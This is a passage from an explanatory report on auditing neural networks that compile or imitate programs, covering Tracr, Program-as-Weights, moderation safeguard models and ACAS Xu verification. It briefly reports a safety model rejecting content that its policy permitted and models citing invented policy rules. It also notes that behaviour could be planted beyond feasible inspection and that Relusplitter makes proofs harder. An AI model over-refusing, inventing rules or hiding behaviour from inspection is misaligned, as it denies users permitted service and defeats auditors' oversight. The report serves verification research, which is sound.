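| Compiler | Grounds for expecting a match | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cajal, by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues | Proof covering the whole language | The language is tiny |
| *The Neural Compiler* | Outline of a proof covering the whole language | Excludes inputs that cause, for example, division by zero |
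| ALTA, by Shaw and colleagues | Each step of a program corresponds to a defined step in the network | Holds only up to numerical approximation |
| Loom, by Turkcan | Proof for the subtraction layer; 111 tests of the complete system | Some invalid inputs give undefined results |
| Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues | Each operation has a hand-designed component | Approximates numerical functions |
| Percepta's interpreter, by Tzamos | The company asserts a general guarantee and shows examples | The post gives no proof |

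Writing a program directly into weights can make it possible to prove that part of the network is correct, as Turkcan does for a subtraction layer. All 22 instructions use this layer, which calculates each binary digit of the answer with six ReLUs. The proof that the digit is always right takes about a page, and Turkcan also confirmed the result by trying all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Few trained networks have a part whose job is clear enough to state such a theorem, let alone prove it.

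Exact parts can also be combined without introducing new errors. *The Neural Compiler* compares chains of compiled modules with chains of small networks trained to imitate the same operations. One chain squares a number, adds one and cubes the result. The compiled version made no error, even on inputs four times as large as those used to train the networks. On those larger inputs, the trained version's average squared error was 5.9 billion, because each network received inputs unlike its training data and passed its errors on to the next. Testing one part at a time is therefore much more informative when the parts are exact.

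### Rounding and soft attention

Proofs usually treat weights as exact numbers, but computers round them. Engineers often round heavily to fit a network onto a small chip. One common 8-bit format keeps only four significant binary digits, so between 128 and 256 it can represent only multiples of 16. In the hand-compiled aircraft network, the biases of 200 and 199 both become 192, and both weights of −100 become −96. The two halves of *u* are then identical and cancel out, so the network never issues a warning.

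Percepta's design is sensitive to rounding. To fetch the value stored at position *i*, the network must score that position highest. Its attention heads score each position *j* with a formula equivalent to 2*ij* − *j*², which equals *i*² − (*i* − *j*)² and is therefore greatest when *j* is *i*. The right position scores exactly 1 more than its neighbours, however large the scores become. But 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent every whole number above 4,096², so from position 4,097 onwards rounding can erase the difference. With 64-bit numbers, the problem begins at around position 95 million. For runs of millions of steps, an auditor would have to check the number format as well as the weights.

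Softmax causes another small discrepancy because it never gives any position a proportion of exactly zero. Tracr's factor of 100 makes the leakage negligible. Turkcan uses a factor of 10. When Loom fetches an instruction, any instruction whose address is off by one bit still gets about two billionths of the correct instruction's weight. Such errors could build up over thousands of passes, so the last layer resets any stored value within 0.1 of −1 or 1 to exactly that number. Turkcan also built a version that always picks the highest-scoring position, apart from deliberate ties, and it gave identical results on every program tested.

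### Inputs that the source would reject

A conventional program often stops with an error message when something goes wrong, while a network always produces an output. ALTA's interpreter runs the source program directly and reports an error if the program tries to use an undefined value. The compiled network has no such check, and Shaw and colleagues say only that the encoding of an undefined value is "not well specified" there.

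Loom has a similar weakness. One of its instructions finds the memory address of a given value. If the value is stored twice, the network returns a blend of the two addresses, which is not a valid address. Turkcan's compiler relies on this not happening but does not check for it.

Auditors can handle both cases by adding an ordinary check that rejects forbidden inputs before they reach the network. They first need an accurate description of which inputs are forbidden, and for a program like Loom's Sudoku solver, that description must also cover values the program calculates partway through a run.

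### Training after construction

Bunel and colleagues objected that training would break the weights that early compilers set so precisely. The same objection applies to the aircraft network, whose biases of 200 and 199 have to stay exactly 1 apart. If training raises the first to 200.6, a change of 0.3%, the network will warn about every aircraft within 1.99 km, including those flying away.

Good results on the training examples do not rule out this kind of damage. Shaw and colleagues proved that if part of an ALTA program could be removed without changing any answer on a training set, some weights in the compiled network could take any value without changing those answers. If the training set includes no emergencies, for example, the weights that encode a rule for a rare emergency might change without affecting any training answer.

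Engineers can freeze the compiled part and train only what surrounds it, but readable constants can become misleading if they are left trainable. *The Neural Compiler* reports an experiment with a pendulum in which the compiled part contained the known equation for gravity with one adjustable constant, whose true value was 9.81. A small trainable network beside it was meant to learn the friction. After training, the constant was 5.16, an error of 47%, because the network had learned part of gravity's effect. Yet the combined model's average squared error was about 18 times lower than that of a network trained without the equation, so an auditor who read the constant and saw the good predictions would have had good reason to believe it. When the compiled part contained the whole equation, including friction, training recovered the constant to within 0.08%.

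### Whether the structure stays legible

Lindner and colleagues tested whether a compiled network keeps its structure when training makes it more compact. They froze the weights of a Tracr network and trained one additional matrix to compress the vector that holds its intermediate values into a shorter one. The training loss penalised wrong answers and any difference between the compressed network's intermediate values and the original ones.

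The letter-counting network could shrink from 14 places to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. In a version with 8 places, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own places, and the network dropped the information about letters other than "x", which the task does not require.

Compression changed the structure of a network for sorting numbers. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate values had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers traced most of the difference to the variable that stores where each number should go. Tracr had encoded this variable with a separate slot for each possible destination, while the compressed network used a single number. An auditor relying on Tracr's labels would have misread the variable, even though the training had explicitly rewarded keeping it the same.

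In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to transfer compiled programs into an existing language model, GPT-2. They trained the model to give the right answers on a task while keeping its ordinary abilities. They also trained it so that a linear formula could convert its internal values into those of a Tracr network for the same task. The three tasks were counting the letter "x", adding numbers and checking whether brackets balance.

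On familiar inputs, the model's accuracy was 99.2% for counting, 95.0% for addition and 99.9% for brackets, and the researchers could read the program's variables from its internal values. The model also appeared to use those variables. In the bracket task, adding noise to them reduced its accuracy more than adding noise elsewhere.

The researchers then changed the inputs in ways that would not cause errors in the compiled program. The training texts for counting contained only the letters "x" and "y". When the researchers replaced every "y" with "z", the model's accuracy fell to 4.6%, although a program that counts "x" ignores every other letter. On texts containing only "x", accuracy was 21.9%. The model got 47.8% of additions right when they carried a digit all the way across, as in 299 + 1. Accuracy was high only on the bracket task, where the model scored 96.6% on strings with just one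 bracket missing, compared with 75.3% for a model trained on the answers alone.

Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably does not represent the same variables when inputs differ greatly from those in training. Auditors can therefore rely on a successful reading of a network's variables only for the kinds of input it was checked on. The study used one fairly old model and three simple tasks, so the failures may not be typical of larger models.

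### Networks with known answers

Compiled networks also let auditors test tools for explaining what happens inside a network. With an ordinary trained network, they usually cannot tell whether a tool's explanation is right, because nobody knows what the network is doing. A Tracr network is compiled from a known program, so they can run a tool on its weights and compare the explanation with that program.

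Lindner and colleagues designed Tracr mainly for this purpose. They report that other researchers soon used it to evaluate a method for automatically finding the parts of a transformer that perform a task. Others have used Tracr networks to test software that recovers programs from weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a collection of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers.

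A tool that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones. Success is weaker evidence, because Tracr stores each variable separately, which might make the tool's job easier. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard such tests as a minimum requirement. Compiled networks also tend to have more layers and longer lists of numbers than trained ones, and researchers have begun converting them into networks whose weights look more like trained ones. But making test networks more realistic can make the source program a less exact answer key, as happened after compression in the sorting experiment.

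## What is lost when a network is trained to imitate rules or code?

To make a network imitate a program, engineers fit it to the program's recorded answers rather than calculating particular weights from particular lines of code. An auditor's confidence in the network therefore depends on how the engineers chose the inputs and measured the errors.

### Why a low average error is weak evidence

Researchers call a network that imitates some of a program's behaviour a neural surrogate. Weber, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Compile Programs to Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure formally. The goal is for the network's output *N*(*x*) to be close to the program's output *P*(*x*) for every input *x*. But training reduces an average:

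```
L = average of ℓ(N(x), P(x)) over inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution
```

Here ℓ measures how far apart two outputs are, for example by squaring their difference. To train a network to imitate the aircraft rule, an engineer might collect a million readings from ordinary flights, run the three lines of code on each, and record 1 for a warning and 0 for no warning.

Suppose a rule calls for a warning on only one reading in 100,000. A network that never warns agrees with the rule on 99.999% of readings, and its average squared error is 0.00001. It scores as an excellent imitation but is useless as a warning system.

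Testing the network on more readings from ordinary flights is an inefficient way to check for missed warnings. If *n* random tests reveal no errors, a standard statistical bound gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million tests without an error would therefore put the overall error rate below one in a million. But only about 30 of those readings would call for a warning, and under the same bound, the network could still miss almost one warning in ten.

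An auditor who still has the source program can invent thousands of emergencies and use the program to find the right answer to each. Auditors of a network trained on human judgements would have to pay people to judge every new case. Even with the program, an auditor can test only the kinds of emergency they think of, unless engineers can prove something about the network's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs, which is sometimes possible for small networks.

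### Why no weight corresponds to a rule

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not reward the network for keeping the program's intermediate steps. The hand-compiled aircraft network had one number for "near" and another for "closing". A trained network with 50 ReLUs might reach the same answers through units that respond to mixtures of distance and speed, with some units correcting the errors of others.

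Many different sets of weights also produce identical outputs. For example, an engineer can double the weights and bias that feed into a ReLU and halve the weights that carry its result forward without changing the network's answers, so it makes little sense to ask which weight contains the 2 in "2 km". An auditor can print every weight and record every number in a run without learning the rule or what any of the numbers stands for. The auditor also has no separate `closing` line to test.

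### Giving the compiler the program's text

Ordinary imitation uses only a program's answers. Weber and colleagues built a compiler that also uses the program's text. The compiler is a neural network that takes the text of a short C function and generates the 65 weights and biases of a tiny network meant to imitate that function. The researchers trained the compiler on about 30,000 C programs, adjusting it to reduce the average error of the tiny networks it generated.

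The generated weights are only a starting point, and engineers then train the tiny network on recorded answers as usual. On 1,000 programs outside the compiler's training data, networks that started from generated weights had on average 9.5 times less error than networks that started from random weights and used the same data. On four established benchmark programs, they had 1.9 times less error. The benefit varied widely, and the generated weights did not help in about a fifth of the cases in the larger test.

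One of the benchmark functions calculates the distance between two colours. Weber and colleagues replaced it with a surrogate inside a program that reduces a picture to five colours. Even when the surrogate was trained on all the data, the resulting pictures had an average similarity of only 0.73 to those from the exact program, where 1 means identical. The original function is the school formula for the distance between two points, which an auditor could check in a minute. Using the program's text makes training more efficient but does not guarantee that the network computes what the text specifies.

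### A readable half and an unreadable half

*Program-as-Weights*, from July 2026, applies a similar idea to descriptions in plain language. A developer might ask for a function that decides whether an email needs immediate attention. A language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the request as a clear statement of the task, with a few examples of inputs and correct outputs. A second model of the same size uses the request and the restatement to generate an adapter, a set of corrections to the weights of a smaller language model with 0.6 billion weights. Every compiled function shares this small model, whose own weights stay frozen. To run a function, the software attaches its adapter and puts the restatement before the user's input.

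An adapter contains about 38.5 million numbers and takes up 23 MB after compression. The compiler does not choose these numbers one by one. It corrects each frozen weight matrix by adding the product of two smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, and it makes each of these by blending 64 shared matrices:

```
A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₆₄A₆₄
```

An adapter for sorting email and one for repairing damaged data files combine the same components with different coefficients. Changing a single coefficient α can alter every number in *A*, so no single entry in the adapter could represent the rule about newsletters.

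The researchers tested the system on descriptions that they had kept out of its training data. The small model with its adapters gave exactly the expected output 73.78% of the time. A model with 32 billion weights scored 68.70% when it received the descriptions directly, but another larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, scored 85.45%. Python programs written by a language model scored 35.81%. On 1,618 descriptions from users of a public demonstration, the small model scored 50.68% and the 32-billion-weight model 51.85%. Exact matching counts a correct answer in a different format as wrong, so the researchers judged 100 of the small model's answers by hand and accepted 65.

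A further analysis compared the networks with Python on 100 descriptions, using four examples of each. Python failed all four examples for 33 of the descriptions, and the networks got 63.6% of those examples right. To detect urgent emails, for instance, the generated programs looked for words such as "today" and "immediately", which also appear in advertisements for the last day of a sale. This works poorly, but anyone who reads the code can see why and predict which emails it will misclassify.

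For another 30 descriptions, the Python code got all four examples right, while the networks got 19% of the examples wrong. On those tasks, choosing the network would mean giving up readable code that had passed every test. Python also did better in this sample than in the main comparison, solving 207 of the 400 examples, or 52%.

### What the restatement tells an auditor

*Program-as-Weights* acknowledges that the adapter is opaque and that people can inspect only the restatement. The researchers checked whether restatements describe their tasks well. People who worked from the original descriptions produced the expected output for 92 of 100 examples, and people who saw only the restatements did so for 88. An auditor can therefore learn from the restatement what the function is supposed to do. But the network took no part in the check, so the results don't show whether the network does what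 the restatement describes.

Other results suggest that the adapter produces most of the behaviour. The same small model scored only 9.84% with a written description but without the adapter. A version trained to use the original description instead of the restatement lost 1.6 percentage points. That loss grew to 4.5 points when the descriptions were full of typing errors, so the restatement contributes something.

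A direct test would be to edit the restatement, leave the adapter alone, and see whether the answers change. For example, someone could change "newsletters can wait" to "newsletters are urgent". *Program-as-Weights* does not report an experiment like this. It measures how much the restatement and the adapter each add to accuracy, but not which one determines the answer when they conflict. Until someone tests this, auditors should treat the restatement as documentation. They can at least run the function on the examples in the restatement, since a wrong answer would show that the network does not follow the text.

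The adapter is harder to check than the machine code that a conventional compiler produces, though the paper compares the two and people find both hard to inspect. Every machine instruction has a documented meaning, while the adapter's weights do not. The C compiler CompCert also comes with a proof that its output matches the source, and the adapter has no such proof.

Compiling a function does help auditors in one way if the alternative is to send every input to a remote language model. The provider of a remote model can change it without notice, but a compiled function is a single file with a version number, so an auditor who has tested the file can confirm that it is still the one in use.

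*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) made these functions more accurate by adding ordinary imitation. Large "teacher" models write thousands of examples from a description, and training on these examples refines the adapter. On descriptions for which the original compiler had produced no exact matches, an AI judge accepted 83.6% of answers, up from 22.4%. Compiling took about 51 seconds instead of 3.5.

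The network now imitates the teachers' interpretation of the description, including their mistakes. Replacing a third of a small teacher's examples with examples from a larger one raised accuracy from 74.6% to 85.1%. An auditor who obtained the examples could read them to see how the teachers had settled cases the description left open.

Deng and colleagues advise developers who need guaranteed correctness to check the network's outputs or keep ordinary code in control. In their demonstration with an animated character, the network translates a request such as "jump twice, then dance" into a short program in a small action language, and the browser checks the program before running it. The network produced the expected actions for 43 of 44 test requests. An auditor can read each program, and the code that decides which programs are allowed, without understanding the network.

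### A content policy in weights or in text

Companies that moderate online content can train a policy into a network or supply it as text with every decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which developers collect thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe under a policy and train a classifier on them. The classifier never receives the policy and learns it only from the labels. When the policy changes, the developers have to retrain the classifier.

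OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy and a piece of content as input, and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A video game forum that restricts posts about cheating could allow posts about one kind of cheating by editing a sentence in its policy, and the new text would apply to the next post.

This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which models apply several policies at once and must get every verdict right to receive credit. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the safeguard models, and suggests that developers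 may prefer one for complex risks.

Applying a written policy to every post also takes a lot of computing power. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran a small safety model, Shieldstral, ten times on each post, once for each type of harm, and each time supplied the full text of a policy for the social network Bluesky. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines. If a classifier misses a harmful post, the reasoning model never checks that post against the written policy, so an auditor has to test the classifier as well.

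A model may also fail to apply a policy it is given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing models for screening images often recognise risky content but do not reliably follow a changed policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the safety model QwenGuard rejected content that the policy in force permitted. OpenAI warns that a model's written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy it was asked to apply, so a moderator who copied that reasoning into a notice to a user might cite a rule that does not exist.

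Even so, rules are easier to edit with the safeguard models than with *Program-as-Weights*, which generates a separate adapter for each description. They use the same weights for every policy, and OpenAI trained them to follow whatever policy they receive. An auditor can change a sentence in the policy, rerun the same posts and see whether the right verdicts change.

### Tesla's driving software

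Tesla has replaced hand-written driving code with a neural network in cars on public roads. According to Fortune (2025), the company did this for city driving in 2024 and for highway driving at the end of September that year, during the version 12 series of its Full Self-Driving software.

An earlier recall shows how precisely Tesla could describe and remove one behaviour before the change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, concerns a "rolling stop" function that let cars pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping if seven conditions held. For example, the system had to detect no relevant pedestrians or moving cars nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. After two meetings with the regulator, Tesla decided to disable the function through a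 software update. The recall covered 53,822 cars.

The recall report does not describe how Tesla programmed the function, but Tesla's engineers could state exactly when it would act and could switch it off as a unit. A network trained on human driving might learn the same behavior from drivers who roll through stop signs, but there would be no list of seven conditions and no function to disable. Engineers could add a separate check that forces the car to stop, or retrain the network on different examples, which might also change how the car behaves in other situations.

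In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Two months later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cited 62 complaints, along with other reports, of violations such as driving through red lights and entering opposing lanes. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes what the system perceived and planned to do. It also asked Tesla to explain how the system works, what caused the violations and by what mechanism the system failed.

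The letter shows what investigators expect from a justification. It is not evidence that replacing the code made the cars less safe, because it covers every version of the software and does not mention neural networks. A manufacturer can log what a network detects and plans if the network is designed to output them. But it is harder to identify the mechanism of a failure when there are no written instructions to trace.

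### Editing and justifying

Imitation does the most damage to editing and justifying. If a regulator extends the aircraft warning from 2 km to 3 km, an engineer has to record new answers and retrain the network instead of changing one number and recompiling. Retraining can change every weight, so the new network might behave differently at 1 km, where the rule has not changed. The auditor therefore has to test the whole system again.

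Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because new mistakes and new correct answers partly cancel out. *Program-as-Weights* reports that accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points when its descriptions were paraphrased, but that figure does not show how many answers changed. An auditor would need to compare the old and new functions input by input before approving even a reworded description.

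People who justify a network's decision with the source program's reasons may be giving the wrong explanation, even when the program would have made the same decision. Suppose the aircraft network also receives the other aircraft's altitude, and nearly all nearby aircraft in the training data were flying low. The network might rely partly on altitude and still agree with the rule on almost every recorded flight. If it warns about a low aircraft that is 1.4 km away and closing, the rule would have warned because the aircraft was within 2 km and closing, but the network may have warned partly because the aircraft was low.

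An auditor can still test part of the explanation by changing the distance to 2.5 km and checking whether the warning stops. Changing only the altitude might reveal the network's hidden reliance on it, but the auditor would first have to suspect that altitude matters, as with clothing in Kroll's credit example. The network could be relying on any input, alone or in combination with others.

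## Can a network that replaces a rule table be proved safe?

Auditors cannot guess every input that might reveal a fault, but they can sometimes prove that a network has a property across a whole range of inputs. Much of the research on such proofs concerns the networks that Julian and colleagues trained to replace a collision-avoidance table of over 2 gigabytes.

The table belongs to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers used a mathematical model of encounters to calculate a score for each advisory in each situation the table lists. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated in altitude, and the previous advisory. The system can advise "clear of conflict", which requires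 no turn, or a turn to the left or right that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

The compressed version consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until altitude separation is lost (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and outputs a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

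### Splitting on each ReLU

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that can prove properties of networks this size. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

A program called a verifier tries to prove a property by searching for an input that violates it. If the verifier establishes that none exists, the property holds. If it finds one, called a counterexample, the auditor has a concrete failure to examine.

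The search would be easy without ReLUs, because the rest of the network consists of weighted sums, and standard algorithms solve linear equations and inequalities quickly. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a verifier can split the problem into two cases and check each separately.

The hand-compiled aircraft network is small enough to verify on paper. With *d* as the distance in kilometres, its number for "near" was:

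```
u = ReLU(100(2 − d)) − ReLU(100(2 − d) − 1)
```

Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the network warns about every aircraft within 1.9 km that is closing at 1 m/s or more. Over this range, 100(2 − d) is at least 10, so both ReLUs receive positive values and *u* is always 1. The number for "closing" is also always 1, so the network always warns, and the auditor can prove this without splitting.

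If the auditor extends the claim to 2 km, the input to the second ReLU ranges from −1 to 199, so the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. When that input is positive, *d* is below 1.99, *u* is 1 and the network warns. When it is negative or zero, *u* equals 100(2 − d), and the network fails to warn if *d* is 1.995 or more. The verifier would report a counterexample such as 1.997 km.

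A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, then corrects the mismatch, and splits the ReLU into separate cases only after correcting it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each ReLU can receive. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before these ranges determined which case applied to each of the others.

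Reluplex checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One is that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. This took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. Another property is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested.

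A network can violate a property and still behave acceptably. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn after the danger has passed. Reluplex also found an input on which a network contradicted the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

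Reluplex treats the weights as plain arithmetic, so unlike some other kinds of proof, it doesn't require anyone to understand the network's mechanism. The auditor learns that a property holds without learning why it holds.

### Why some networks resist proof

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but every known algorithm for finding one or proving that none exists can take exponentially long in the worst case.

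Their proof compiles logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the type known as 3-SAT has many conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The solver has to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a condition with parts *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

```
y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))
```

If at least one part is true, the sum is 1 or more, the ReLU gives 0, and *y* is 1. If all three are false, *y* is 0. The network adds up the results for all *n* conditions, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total *n*. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

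General programs can be even harder to analyse. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Many other questions about programs are also undecidable. A ReLU network like those in ACAS Xu does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so a verifier that splits cases will always reach an answer if it has enough time. The network is in this respect easier to analyse than an arbitrary program, but it is harder to analyse than the table it replaced, because a computer can check every entry of a table in a single pass.

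### What verifiers can settle now

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Their developers compare them in an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The questions covered the same ten properties that had taken Reluplex days, including one it could not settle.

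Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The best tool settled 80% of 200 questions about two image-recognition networks and 63% of a deliberately hard set of 60. Most of these questions are narrow, such as whether tiny changes to the pixels of one picture could change its label. The only transformers in the competition are image models with two or three layers, which the organisers of that test shrank to make verification feasible.

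Verifiers can also help bound the worst-case error, which is hard to infer from the average error. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, consider replacing one network with a smaller one. They join the two into a single network that runs both on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. Bounds on the joined network's output therefore limit how much the outputs of the two original networks can differ.

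The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's weights as well as on the function they compute. One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but its properties become harder to prove. It alters ReLUs that would otherwise stay in one case throughout the range being checked, so that verifiers have to consider both cases separately. In theory, someone could also plant behaviour in a network that no feasible inspection would find.

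Auditors also need to know whether they can trust the verifier. They can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but the competition does not yet require comparable evidence when a tool reports that a property holds. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning tool gave one wrong or unsupported answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote most of it. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

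### When the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof's

Many proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but the computers that run those networks round their numbers. In the 8-bit format described earlier, the hand-compiled aircraft network never warns, so the proof about aircraft within 1.9 km no longer applies to the network in use.

Verifiers also round their own calculations. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at intervals and corrected it when it grew too large. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee them. Other researchers found that Reluplex occasionally reported false counterexamples because of rounding, as Jia and Rinard (2021) recount in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural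 Networks via Input Quantization*.

The verification competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small margin, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the inputs to meet the limits exactly and ran every counterexample on the same version of the same software. They acknowledge that when a counterexample lies extremely close to a boundary, whether it counts as a violation can still depend on how the software does the arithmetic.

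### Safety over a whole flight

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single output. Suppose an auditor has proved that the system orders a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead. The turn might still be too slow to prevent a collision. One second later, the system issues a new advisory based on new readings, possibly from a different network. To prove that the aircraft avoid each other, the auditor also has to reason about how they move.

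Bak and Tran tried to prove that such a network is safe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The system fails if the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

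They divided these near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the difference in altitude had been shrinking, then worked backwards. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept only the ones in which the system would have issued the advisory that leads to the near-collision. Then they repeated the process for the second before that.

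If no earlier situation remains, the system can never reach that near-collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, they are outside the system's range, and the search has found a complete path from a safe distance to a near-collision.

Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks to keep the number of situations finite. Some paths might exist only because of the rounding, so they replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. They usually found a genuine failure within a minute.

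In one failure, the intruder approached from behind while the other aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the system ordered a turn back into that path. In another, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the collision.

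Random simulation is much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17.07 unsafe paths per batch. When they ran another 100 batches in which the difference in altitude was shrinking, the average fell to 0.07, so at least 93 of those batches had no failures. An auditor who ran only one of them would probably have concluded that the system was safe.

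The simulations also missed whole types of encounter. Most of the failures they found involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In 150 million encounters at the same altitude, they found no failure in which the aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

Despite the paper's title, these results do not show that compression made ACAS Xu unsafe, because Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table they replaced. The table might lead to some of the same collisions. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to escape. Bak and Tran suggest that changing the design to extend the range might prevent this. The jump in the angle looks more like a weakness of the network, but only a test of the table could confirm that. Outsiders would struggle to run that test, because the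 developers told Jia and Rinard that, for regulatory reasons, they could not release the training data.

Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the system with rounding never allows a near-collision if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks without rounding, or to slightly lower speeds. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks.

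### Rounding the inputs

Engineers can make proofs much easier by building the rounding into the system. Jia and Rinard proposed rounding each reading to the nearest value on a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. The hand-compiled aircraft network became exact for a similar reason when its sensors reported distances only in steps of 10 metres.

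Jia and Rinard trained two networks on a table generated with an open-source relative of ACAS Xu. Their grid had 860,672 combinations of 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each of the two aircraft. Running the larger network on all of them took less than a second. An auditor can then check any number of single-output properties against the recorded answers. Checking one property, which involved only 60 combinations, took 0.002 seconds, compared with 171 seconds for a conventional verifier.

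This method also avoids the floating-point problem, provided that engineers run the check with the same software and hardware as the aircraft. The network's size and design hardly matter, because the check only has to run it, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with five inputs and 41 values for each has about 116 million combinations, which a computer can check. With ten inputs there would be about 13 quadrillion, and even a small image has thousands of inputs.

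An exhaustive check finds a network's mistakes but does not correct them. Jia and Rinard's larger network gave the same advice as the table for 98.54% of combinations and different advice for the other 12,600 or so.

### A small table for the exceptions

A Safety Net corrects such mistakes by storing the right answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, studied this design in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They run a trained network at every point on the grid and compare its advice with the original table. Wherever the two differ, they copy the original entry into a much smaller table. In use, the system checks the small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there.

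The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point. A worse network only makes the small table longer. Engineers can therefore achieve semantic preservation on the grid even with a network produced by imitation.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
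|---|---|---|
| Points on the grid | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the small table | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |

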